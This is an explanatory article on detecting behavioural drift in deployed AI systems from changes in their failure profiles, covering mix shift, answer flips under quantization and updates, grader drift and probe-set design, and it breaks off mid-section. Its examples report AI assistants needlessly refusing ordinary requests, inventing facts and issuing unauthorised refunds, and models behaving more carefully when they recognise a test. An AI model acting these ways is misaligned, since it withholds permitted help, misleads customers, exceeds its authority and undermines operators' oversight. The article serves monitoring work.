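# Detecting behavioural drift in deployed AI systems from changes in how they fail

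## What behavioural drift is and what it means for failures to change shape

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a deployed AI system responds to the same kinds of input. The system may be a chatbot that answers customers, a coding assistant, or a model that flags hospital patients at risk. Its operator usually tested it before release and now tracks only its accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. Accuracy falls when the system starts failing more often, but it can stay the same when the system starts failing in different ways, which can do more harm than a small drop in accuracy.

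For example, the operator of a customer-support assistant built on a language model might draw 2,000 conversations at random each month and have a reviewer label each one as a success or as one of four kinds of failure.

| | Month one | Month two |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | 80 (4.0%) | 40 (2.0%) |
| Formatting error | 50 (2.5%) | 40 (2.0%) |
| Invented fact | 20 (1.0%) | 50 (2.5%) |
| Unauthorised action | 10 (0.5%) | 30 (1.5%) |
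| All failures | 160 (8.0%) | 160 (8.0%) |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |

The differences between the columns are statistically significant, so if customers asked about the same things in both months and the same reviewer followed the same instructions, the assistant has changed even though its accuracy has not. Half of the failures in month one were needless refusals, in which the assistant declined an ordinary request and the customer asked again or asked for a person. In month two, half of the failures (80 of 160) were invented facts or unauthorised actions, up from 30 in month one. The assistant described a returns policy that does not exist, for example, or issued a refund without permission. Customers have no reason to complain about these failures at the time. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline's policies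 did not allow, and a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) notes that no part of that system compared the chatbot's claims with the airline's policies.

### Terms

Each failure row of the table is a failure mode, a named way of going wrong. A month's column gives its failure profile, the rate of each failure mode in that month. The profile's size is the share of conversations that fail, 8% in both months, and its shape is how those failures divide among the modes. They divide 50%, 31%, 13% and 6% in month one, and 25%, 25%, 31% and 19% in month two. Matching month two's counts would mean relabelling 50 of month one's 160 failures. Month one is the baseline, the period or model version with which the operator compares later behaviour. The reviewer is the grader. A grader can be a person, a program that checks outputs by rule, or another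 AI model working from a scoring prompt.

The table leaves out scenario types, which are defined classes of situation that the system meets, such as refund requests or edits to a large codebase. A failure profile can cover all of the system's traffic or a single scenario type, and the narrower profile is often more informative. In a small manual check of successive Claude models on coding prompts, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database and authentication functions stayed stable, while tasks involving structured JSON data drifted more. One version wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra metadata.

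Real measurements readily turn up failure profiles that are nearly equal in size but quite different in shape. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives accuracies of 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. However, o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and declined 52%. These are two models rather than one system at two dates, but an operator who replaced o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini and tracked only accuracy would see only a two-point drop.

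One can also put a number on drift itself. *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing requests in language-model systems, does so with a statistic *D*: the probability that a request meets a different type of outcome after an update than before it. In practice one estimates *D* from a stored set of test requests:

$$D \approx \frac{\text{stored requests whose outcome type changed}}{\text{all stored requests}}$$

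The outcome types are broad: answer, abstain, escalate to a person, or authorise an action. If 60 of 1,000 stored requests change outcome type, *D* is 0.06. Some of the 60 may have changed for the better, so someone needs to read those conversations before judging the change. *D* can also miss changes that matter for the support assistant. A true returns policy and an invented one both count as "answer", so the rise from 20 invented facts to 50 could leave *D* unchanged. A grader therefore needs to read the content of the answers as well.

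None of this vocabulary is standard. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe common terminology for the field as nascent in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses "disposition drift" for a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. This is narrower than behavioural drift, but averages can hide it too. In a preliminary run over seven such tendencies, Kaplan saw clear shifts in two while the overall score did not move.

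### Capability and behaviour

A system's capability is what it can do with a suitable prompt, while its behaviour is what it does with the prompt it gets. Monitoring in deployment measures behaviour, and people can easily mistake a change in behaviour for a loss of capability.

In the best-known case, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 50 programming problems and sent the raw output to an online judge, which ran it. The share that ran and passed fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had begun to wrap its code in punctuation that formats code in a chat window but is not valid Python. When Chen and colleagues removed this punctuation, the June version's pass rate rose to 70%, while the March version's stayed at 52%. The June version wrote better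 programs, but its added punctuation broke any product that fed the output straight to an interpreter.

Chen and colleagues' other headline result, on prime numbers, is harder to interpret. The first version of their study tested only primes, and GPT-4's accuracy seemed to collapse between March and June. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* then tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". On that evidence, neither version could do the task, and only the default guess had changed. Chen and colleagues' later version mixes 500 primes with 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. Always guessing "prime" would score 50% on that mixture, so the March version must have been doing more than that. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. The essay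 used products of two primes with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in their range, most of which can be identified by their last digit.

The June version stopped writing out its steps, though the prompt asked for them, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. The March version scored only 59.6% when the prompt did not ask for steps, so most of the fall came from the model no longer writing them out, which is a change in behaviour. Showing that the model had lost the ability would require searching for prompts that bring the steps back and finding none.

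The essay offers a general reason to expect this pattern. Models acquire capabilities in pre-training, a long and expensive first stage that is not repeated for a given model, while fine-tuning is cheap, frequent and mostly changes behaviour. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) sorts what can change under further training into three groups: what a model can do if prompted ideally (CAN), what it does by default (WILL), and how reliably it carries out instructions (HOW). One of the models tested, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen trained further on legal data, gained 0.4% on a standard knowledge benchmark and 0.7% on a standard instruction-following one. But its multilingual robustness, which the paper classes as competence, fell by 16.4%, so the model lost some capability in an area that those two benchmarks do not cover.

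Needless refusals in the support table belong under WILL, formatting errors under HOW, and invented facts mostly under CAN, where *CapTrack* puts faithfulness to sources. Unauthorised actions don't fit well in any category. *CapTrack*'s tool tests score whether a model picks the right tool with the right arguments, and an assistant can do both perfectly while issuing a refund it wasn't authorised to issue. Sorting failures this way is useful because they need different repairs, even when they feel much the same to a user whose workflow has stopped working. A new line in the prompt may cure needless refusals, but it is much less likely to restore a lost ability to use a language.

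### Where apparent drift comes from

The support example assumed steady customers and a steady reviewer. Drop those assumptions and five things could have produced month two's column:

- New weights: the provider replaces the model's learned parameters, sometimes, as Kaplan points out, under an unchanged name.
- A changed system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation) or changed surrounding software, as in the Claude Code incident that Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes.
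- A serving fault: the weights are intact, but the machinery that runs them damages the output, as when a misconfiguration put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts, one of the bugs in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.
- A change in what users ask, also known as mix shift when some scenario types become more common and others rarer.
- A change in the grader: a new reviewer, new instructions, or a new version of the AI model that does the scoring.

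New weights, a changed system prompt and a serving fault are all changes in the system that alter its response to a given message, so they all count as behavioural drift. A new system prompt counts even though it leaves the weights unchanged, because customers interact with the whole system, not just the model.

A change in what users ask leaves the response to any given message as it was, and yet it can reproduce the support table in full. Let the assistant handle only delivery questions and refund requests, with these failure rates, which never change:

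| | Delivery questions | Refund requests |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | 5% | 1% |
| Formatting error | 2.75% | 1.75% |
| Invented fact | 0.25% | 3.25% |
| Unauthorised action | 0% | 2% |
| All failures | 8% | 8% |

In month one, customers send 1,500 delivery questions and 500 refund requests. In month two the numbers swap, perhaps because the holidays are over. Expected refusals fall from 1,500 × 5% + 500 × 1% = 80 to 500 × 5% + 1,500 × 1% = 40. Unauthorised actions rise from 500 × 2% = 10 to 1,500 × 2% = 30. The same calculation gives the correct totals for the other two rows. The operator has a real problem, because three times as many unauthorised actions are now going through, but the assistant has always handled refund requests this way, so rolling back its latest release would not help.

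The rates are made up, but the pattern is plausible. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) had models return answers in a strict data format and found that Claude Sonnet 5 failed at almost the same rate on two sets of questions, 21.1% on financial questions and 21.6% on questions that combine several sources. Stray Markdown formatting accounted for 81.4% of the 43 failures on the second set, while no single category clearly dominated the 24 failures on the financial set. An operator whose traffic moved from one set to the other would see the failures change shape while the failure rate held steady, even though the model had not changed.

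A change in the grader can shift the scores even when the outputs stay the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three AI graders score the same fixed set of research proposals, so any difference had to come from the grader. One new version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Another gave 93% of the proposals the same score. In essay marking, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that an upgrade within one model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. If month two's grader is better at catching invented facts and more lenient about refusals, part of the change in the support table comes from the grader. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, concludes that every alarm from an AI-graded monitor is ambiguous until somebody checks the grader. Li does this by having the grader re-score a fixed set of items that people labelled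 beforehand.

Bajaj uses "model drift" for both a provider's silent update and a shift in users' inputs. Separating the two is more useful to someone deciding what to fix, though they are not fully independent, because people adapt to the systems they use. Customers who learn that the assistant now grants refunds easily, for example, will ask for more of them.

### The order of the work

Detecting drift starts with choosing which categories of scenario and failure to count. These must be chosen before anyone looks at the new data, because anyone who searches through enough categories afterwards will find one that changed. Categories also help explain changes in the average. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) compares a "pro" and a "flash" version of Google's Gemini that differ by 4.8% on a benchmark, and finds that the pro version makes markedly fewer errors of computation and incomplete reasoning.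 A developer can then check whether that was the intended improvement.

Next, the operator measures the baseline, including how much the unchanged system's behaviour varies between two runs of the same questions. Many operators seem to lack such a baseline. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report were still asking whether anyone had established baselines and how large a deviation should trigger a review.

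The operator tests whether the new profile differs from the baseline by more than that noise. If it does, the operator then identifies which scenario type and failure mode changed, and which of the five sources caused the change. It makes sense to act only after this step, because the remedies have little in common. New weights may require a return to the earlier version, and a serving fault may require a repair. A changed grader may need recalibration, while a change in customers' questions may require better handling of refund requests. The operator may also have to weigh one failure against another. If a new release did cause month two's profile, it also halved the needless refusals, so rolling it back would bring those refusals back.

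## How a steady average can hide a change

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If scenario type *s* makes up a share $w_s$ of the traffic, and the system gets a share $a_s$ of it right, then

$$A = \sum_s w_s a_s$$

With $w'_s$ and $a'_s$ for the same quantities in a later period, the change in accuracy splits exactly into two sums:

$$A' - A = \sum_s w_s\,(a'_s - a_s) \; + \; \sum_s a'_s\,(w'_s - w_s)$$

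The first sum collects changes in how well the system handles each scenario type, and the second collects changes in how often each type comes up. The total can stay steady through a real change if the change affects a scenario type that rarely comes up, if a shift in the mix of types offsets it, or if gains on some types cancel losses on others. It can also stay steady when the new failures are more serious than the old ones, because the formula counts every failure equally.

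### Dilution

Let 2% of the support assistant's conversations concern gift cards, and let accuracy on them fall from 90% to 60% while everything else stays as it was. Overall accuracy falls by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. If the operator grades 2,000 conversations a month and accuracy is about 92%, the difference between two months has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.92 \times 0.08}{2000}} \approx 0.0086$$

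or 0.86 points. Two months of an assistant that hasn't changed at all will typically differ by about that much, so a fall of 0.6 points looks like nothing. With a conventional significance test at the 5% level, the operator would catch it about one time in ten. Catching it four times in five would take roughly 33,000 graded conversations a month.

Even if the assistant got every gift-card conversation wrong, overall accuracy would fall by 1.8 points, and the operator would catch that only about half the time. As a rule of thumb for this sample size, a scenario's share of traffic multiplied by its fall in accuracy has to reach about 2.4 points before the operator is likely to detect the change. For example, a 10-point fall across a quarter of the traffic would be enough.

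The 2,000 conversations are enough to reveal the change, though, if the operator has been counting gift card conversations separately. About 40 of them concern gift cards, and failures among those 40 go from 4 to 16. The standard error for the difference between two samples that small is about 9 points, so a 30-point rise in the failure rate is more than three standard errors.

### Mix shift

Now take an assistant that gets worse at everything:

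| | Share, month one | Accuracy, month one | Share, month two | Accuracy, month two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 60% | 95% | 80% | 92% |
| Hard questions | 40% | 70% | 20% | 67% |
| All questions | 100% | 85% | 100% | 87% |

Accuracy falls three points on both kinds of question, but the average rises by two. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. In the formula, the first sum is −3, and the second is +5 because a fifth of the traffic has moved to questions on which the assistant does 25 points better. Poor performance can itself raise the average this way, if people stop bringing hard questions to an assistant that handles them badly.

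An operator who has the scenario labels can undo the effect by applying month one's shares to month two's accuracies, which gives 0.6 × 92 + 0.4 × 67 = 82%, down from 85%. This corrects only for shifts between the scenario types the operator has defined. If the hard questions got harder, the three-point fall may still come from the questions rather than the assistant. Formal decompositions of a performance drop go further and are most useful for tracing its cause.

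### The GPT-4 prime-number study

A tester who chooses the questions also decides how much each kind of question counts toward the average. The 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 had become worse at identifying prime numbers was largely about this choice.

In the first version of the study by Chen and colleagues, which tested only primes, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes the headlines that followed about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told the magazine that it was very hard to say in general whether either model tested, GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5, was getting better or worse.

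The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a test made only of primes can't distinguish a model that checks for factors from one that answers "prime" by default. Their own test on composites had suggested that only the default guess had changed, from "prime" to "composite", and they found support for this in the transcripts. In one, the March version listed every candidate factor of 19,997, tested none of them, and said the number was prime. Kapoor suggested to *Scientific American* that fine-tuning after March might have included fewer primes, but this was speculation because OpenAI had not published what it changed.

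On the balanced set of primes and composites in Chen and colleagues' revised study, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The revision's confusion matrices, which compare the models' answers with the correct ones, show that GPT-4's June version correctly called 49.9% of the numbers composite and wrongly called another 48.8% composite. It therefore answered "composite" for 98.7% of the numbers (the paper misprints the sum as 99.7%), so Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the June version.

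These figures are enough to work out accuracy on primes and composites separately. The June version got 1.2 of the 50 percentage points of primes right, which is the 2.4% of the first study again. If the March version's 97.6% on primes carried over too, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites to reach 84.0% overall. One can then calculate how the two versions would have compared on other mixtures:

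| Test set | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Only primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half primes, half composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| All whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 (11% primes) | 73% | 89% |
| Only composites | 70% | 99.8% |

The same two versions show a large drop in accuracy, a smaller drop or an improvement depending on the share of primes in the test, and they score the same when primes make up about 24% of it. On all whole numbers in the range, the June version would have scored higher only because "composite" is the right answer 89% of the time.

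The revised paper's 70% conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the March version, because a model that almost always answers "prime" would get hardly any composites right. The different choice of composites could explain at least some of this conflict. Of the 16,907 composites between 1,000 and 20,000, the range that Chen and colleagues sampled, 67% are even or end in 5. A model that spotted those by their last digit and called everything else prime would score 83.7% on a balanced set, almost exactly what the March version scored. It would also get all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites wrong, because none of them had a small factor.

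The match could be luck, and the transcripts contain evidence on both sides. Chen and colleagues inspected eight of the March version's answers by hand and found the logic mostly sound, with seven of the eight conclusions correct. They present the 19,997 transcript as an example of correct reasoning. When they asked the same question again, the model wrote out a quotient for each candidate factor, which comes close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had said would be clear evidence of reasoning. But the March version also stated that 4,323 leaves a remainder when divided by 3 (it doesn't) and called it prime. Most likely, the March version caught the easy composites, sometimes worked through the rest, and otherwise answered "prime" by default. "Almost always guesses prime" would then be true only of composites without small factors. Scoring the composites by their smallest factor would settle most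 of this.

### Cancelling flips

Gains in one scenario type can cancel losses in another. If the assistant gets three points better on refunds and three points worse on an equal volume of deliveries, the average stays the same. Breaking the results down by scenario type reveals this, but not cancellation within a type, where the assistant starts failing 50 items it used to get right and gets another 50 right that it used to fail. To detect those changes, the operator has to run the same items through both versions. Live traffic seldom repeats exactly, so this usually means keeping a probe set, which is a fixed collection of test inputs.

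An item whose result changes between versions is a flip, and one that goes from right to wrong is a negative flip. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as the share of all *N* test items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\text{items with old right and new wrong}\}$$

The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative one, so it can be small even when both rates are large. The denominator of the negative flip rate varies between papers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items that the old version got right, so if the old version had 80% accuracy, a negative flip rate of 4% on Yan and colleagues' definition becomes 5% on theirs. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) measures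 "correctness agreement", the share of items that both versions get right, which is the old accuracy minus the negative flip rate on Yan and colleagues' definition.

Flips occur even when nobody has tried to change anything. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers of identical design, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Both scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those were negative flips, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images without improving accuracy. Independent mistakes would produce a much higher rate of negative flips, 17%. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same in language models. When they retrained a BERT model with new random seeds, its accuracy at recognising paraphrases stayed at 86.03%, with 4.17% negative flips. On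 another task, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points and produced 2.82% negative flips, about eight times the gain.

The best-known evidence on current language models concerns compression. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, such as 4 bits per number instead of 16, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Developers usually justify it by showing that benchmark accuracy barely changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six quantization schemes with the uncompressed models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Only one scheme, which kept 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, produced few flips. Harder tasks produced more flips. With 4-bit weights, 8–16% of answers flipped on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 3–6% on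 PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. These counts leave out answers that changed from one wrong option to another, which would add 20–40% on the multiple-choice tests.

It is surprising that right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes nearly balance, because a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Also, when a model changes a wrong answer on a four-option question, two of the three remaining options are still wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. Compression adds small errors to the probabilities, which can change an answer only when the margin is narrow, and margins are narrower on questions the model gets wrong. For Llama2-70b on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, and 4-bit compression changed 5.0% of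 its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

Suppose a model with those rates of change gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. It loses 30 right answers, and about 53 of its wrong answers change. If a third of those changes land on the right option, as they would by chance, the model gains 18 right answers and accuracy falls by 1.2 points. Dutta and colleagues found that the fraction is typically higher than a third, because the remaining options aren't equally likely. If half do, the model gains about 26 and accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, although 56 answers have switched between right and wrong.

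*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) supports the main finding but also shows that changes for the worse and for the better do not always balance. The study quantized reward models, which score candidate answers so that other software can choose among them. In the most striking case, 119 of 2,985 decisions changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, and accuracy moved by only 0.03 points. At the other extreme, 265 decisions got worse and 101 got better, and accuracy fell by 5.49 points. More decisions got worse than got better in all 24 combinations of six models and four quantization methods, and in 15 of them the imbalance was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy therefore often does move, but it is a poor guide to how many decisions have changed.

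The largest count comes from *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026), which tested models that pick one option from a fixed list, such as which of 77 things a bank customer wants. Over 31,275 questions, a 4-bit version of the larger model got six fewer right than the original. But 436 decisions got worse, 430 got better, and roughly another 135 changed from one wrong answer to another. Restarting the server for a different 4-bit version, with identical settings, changed 0.92% of decisions on a smaller set of questions, so a flip rate needs its own baseline. Very small models flip far more. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and Allan Kevin T, 2026) simulated quantization of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The 6-bit and 8-bit copies had about the same accuracy (49.8% and 49.5%) but gave different answers to 15.8% of the questions.

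It is also possible to estimate flips without grading any answers. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models with their originals. The share of positions at which the model's first choice of next token (a word or part of a word) changed was close to the total variation between the two sets of probabilities, with a median ratio of 1.05. Total variation is the amount of probability one would have to move between tokens to turn one model's prediction into the other's. The result covers only single tokens, and a changed token doesn't always change the answer.

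A provider's update can change a model much more than compression does. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June 2023, while 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Some of these changes are random. When Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

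*Beyond the Mean* (2026) separates change from randomness by sampling several answers to each question. It finds reliable change on 21% of benchmark questions after a minor update to a Llama model and on 28% after a generational update to a Qwen model, both with 7–8 billion parameters. An evaluator who sampled only one answer per question would have missed 42% of the questions that reliably changed. According to *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), the evaluator would also have wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't. It is not yet known whether larger models behave the same way.

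Upgrading an AI grader can also change its individual judgments. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies models that judge whether a document answers a search query. It counts a regression when an upgraded model disagrees with a human label that the old model matched. The regression rate was 22.6% for the upgrade from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0. For one Gemini upgrade, it was 4.8% with a simple prompt and 11.5% with a detailed rubric, so the grader's instructions affect how often an upgrade causes regressions.

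Individual flips can be hard to predict. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu tested several ways of predicting which answers will flip, and none worked best everywhere.

When new errors balance corrected ones, how much the change matters depends on how the answers are used. Shewale and colleagues had reward models choose the best of 64 candidate solutions to mathematics problems. Quantization changed the chosen solution on 14.6–65.7% of problems, depending on the model and method, but changed the final answer on only 2.6–9.6%, because many of the candidates reach the same answer. Dutta and colleagues found clearer harm in open-ended conversation, where compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. People who have learned which questions a system answers reliably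 are also worse off when it starts getting those questions wrong, even if it now gets an equal number of other people's questions right.

### Unequal severity

Accuracy gives a badly formatted reply and an unauthorised refund the same weight. The operator of the support assistant can instead assign each failure mode a cost. If a needless refusal or a formatting error counts 1, an invented fact 5 and an unauthorised action 20, the two months with identical accuracy look like this:

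| | Weight | Month one | Month two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | 1 | 80 × 1 = 80 | 40 × 1 = 40 |
| Formatting error | 1 | 50 × 1 = 50 | 40 × 1 = 40 |
| Invented fact | 5 | 20 × 5 = 100 | 50 × 5 = 250 |
| Unauthorised action | 20 | 10 × 20 = 200 | 30 × 20 = 600 |
| Total harm | | 430 | 930 |

Harm has more than doubled. The weights are a judgement that some people will dispute, but changing them would mostly affect the size of the rise, not its direction. If refusals and formatting errors have a weight of 1, total harm rises for any weights above 1 on invented facts and unauthorised actions. A business that knows the average cost of a wrongful refund can use monetary costs instead of weights.

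A harm score is noisier than a plain count of failures, because one extra unauthorised action moves it as much as twenty extra refusals, and there were only ten such actions in month one. If failures occur independently, chance alone would typically move month one's score of 430 by about 16%, compared with about 8% for the count of 160 failures. The rise to 930 is far too big to be chance, but chance could explain a rise to 500. The score is easier to interpret alongside the four counts than on its own.

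### When an average is enough

An average is enough when one failure is as bad as another and nobody depends on which items fail. A retailer that uses a model to sort a million product photos, and cares only about how many end up in the wrong category, needs to track only accuracy. Accuracy is also enough for a team choosing between two models that nobody uses yet, provided the errors do about equal harm, because there are no old answers to preserve. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone might be enough when the benchmark closely matches the task people will use the model for. Many flips are also harmless. Shewale and colleagues point out that a changed decision does no harm if the model was only guessing before.

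Mix shift is a problem only when the goal is to learn whether the system has changed. A manager deciding how many people to hire to correct the assistant's mistakes needs to estimate next month's total failures. The average over actual traffic is the right figure for that, because it reflects changes in the mix.

If accuracy on a fixed probe set drops by ten points under the same grader, and the drop is far larger than the usual noise, the system has changed, even if nobody has broken the results down. A steady average is much weaker evidence that the system hasn't changed. For the support assistant it is almost no evidence, because unapproved refunds in a small share of conversations may barely move the average.

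## Choosing which scenarios and kinds of failure to track

To catch a change that doesn't show in the average, the operator of the support assistant has to count failures separately by scenario type and by failure mode. This requires a list of scenario types, a list of failure modes, and conversations to grade, which can come from a probe set or from live traffic.

### Probe sets and live traffic

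A probe set gives the system the same inputs every time. If the assistant got 45 of 50 stored gift-card questions right in March and gets 35 of the same 50 right in April, the drop must come from the system, the grader or chance, not from a change in what customers asked. The operator can also count how many answers flipped between right and wrong, and needs to work out the correct answers only once.

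Probe sets become less useful over time, though. Customers ask about products that are newer than the questions, and a new returns policy makes a stored "correct" answer wrong. Developers who see which items fail tend to fix those items. The questions may leak into a later model's training data, or the model may recognise them as a test and behave more carefully than it does with customers. A newer model also tends to make different mistakes from its predecessor (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *PROBELLM*), so a set built around the old mistakes can miss the new ones.

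Huang and colleagues built a program that generates new test questions as it runs. It alternates between unexplored topics and close variants of questions the model has already failed, and it uses only questions with checkable answers. When the program started from MMLU questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 68% of the tests. Because the program steers towards failures, that figure doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. A search like this is a good way to find new items for a probe set, but its failure rate can't be compared from month to month, because it would generate different questions for the next model.

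A random sample of live traffic includes questions that nobody foresaw, and its failure rates estimate how often customers encounter failures. But the mix of questions changes over time, and someone has to work out the right answer to each new one. Privacy rules or contracts may also prevent reviewers from reading some conversations. If the largest business customers opt out of review, the sample will miss any failure that affects only them.

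Most monitoring programmes need both live traffic and a probe set. If failures rise in live traffic but not on the probe set, customers may be asking something the probe set lacks, and the operator can add those questions to it with the personal details removed. If failures rise only on the probe set, the system may have got worse at something customers seldom ask about. One workable routine is to keep a core of the probe set fixed for years and replace perhaps a tenth of the rest each quarter. The old and new items should run side by side for one period, so that the operator doesn't mistake the effect of new questions for a change in the system.

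### Dividing the grading budget

Suppose the operator can grade 2,000 live conversations a month. Gift cards make up 2% of conversations, so a simple random sample would include about 40 of them. That was enough to detect the jump in gift card failures from 10% to 40% in the earlier example. But with 40 conversations in each month, a conventional test at the 5% level has a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 10% only if the failure rate reaches about 36%. With 200 in each month, the test has the same chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%.

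The operator can therefore set a quota, drawing 200 gift-card conversations at random and 1,800 from everything else. The results might look like this:

| | Share of traffic | Graded | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift cards | 2% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Everything else | 98% | 1,800 | 144 | 8% |

Simply adding up the failures gives 184 of 2,000, or 9.2%, which is too high because gift cards make up 10% of the sample and only 2% of the traffic. To estimate the overall rate, the operator weights the two failure rates by their shares of traffic:

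$$0.02 \times 20\% + 0.98 \times 8\% = 8.24\%$$

The same correction works for individual records. Each gift-card conversation gets a weight of 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, and every other conversation gets a weight of 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09.

Here the quota raises the standard error of the overall rate only slightly, from 0.61 points for a proportional sample to 0.63. Quotas for every scenario type raise it more. For example, an operator might track ten types, where the busiest three have 50%, 20% and 10% of the traffic and the other seven share the rest equally. Grading 200 conversations of each type raises the standard error to about 1.06 points, equivalent to a plain random sample of only 650. A sensible compromise is to set a minimum for the few rare scenarios that matter most and divide the rest of the sample in proportion to traffic.

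Quotas require a scenario label before anyone grades the conversation, so a lightweight classifier or a keyword rule has to sort all the traffic. It will miss some gift-card conversations. Those stay in the "everything else" pool, where they can still be sampled, so the overall estimate remains sound. The gift-card figure, however, describes only the conversations that the classifier labelled as such. Replacing the classifier can change that figure even if the assistant hasn't changed.

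An operator can't set a sampling quota for a failure mode as they can for a scenario, because they don't know which conversations contain the failure until they have graded them. But some failures involve an action that can be identified before grading. For example, every unauthorised refund is a refund, so the operator can sample conversations with refunds more heavily and reweight the results afterwards.

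### Finding the scenario types

Much of the list of scenarios comes from knowing the product. The people who run customer support can name the common requests and the ones that cause trouble. Hazard analysis, a practice from safety engineering, starts from a harm, such as a refund paid to a thief, and works back to the situations that could lead to it. For example, a customer might have lost access to their account, or someone might claim to be writing on another person's behalf. These situations belong on the list even if nothing has gone wrong in them yet.

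Both methods find only what somebody thinks to look for. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) provides the best-known evidence of how much this can miss. A diagnostic label usually covers several visibly different kinds of case. "Collapsed lung", for example, includes both untreated patients and patients who already have a drain in the chest, so a model could do well by recognising the drain. The study found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the labels did not distinguish. It measured these differences by adding the missing labels, auditing errors for patterns, and using algorithms to look for groups.

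Recorded attributes, such as a patient's age or a customer's country, are the easiest way to split the data, but they often don't match the cause of the failures. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes this point about medical images, where the cause may be a quirk of one hospital's equipment. For the support assistant, the cause might be a customer changing the request halfway through, which no database field records.

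*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) defines a slice-discovery algorithm as one that takes a trained model and labelled data and returns groups of inputs that are both coherent and unusually error-prone. Without the coherence requirement, an algorithm could return any handful of errors, which would have a 100% error rate but wouldn't help explain why the model fails. *Domino* (2022), a widely used method for images, converts each image into a list of numbers in a form shared with text, clusters the images using both these numbers and the model's errors, and generates a description of each cluster.

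*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) ties the description more closely to the model's workings. It needs a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts human-readable concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predicts the class, such as land bird or waterbird, from those concepts alone. The method starts with the validation images that the model got wrong and has three steps.

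1. It finds the concepts that influence the errors most. For each concept *i*, it forces the concept to "absent" and then to "present" and measures how far the class prediction moves:

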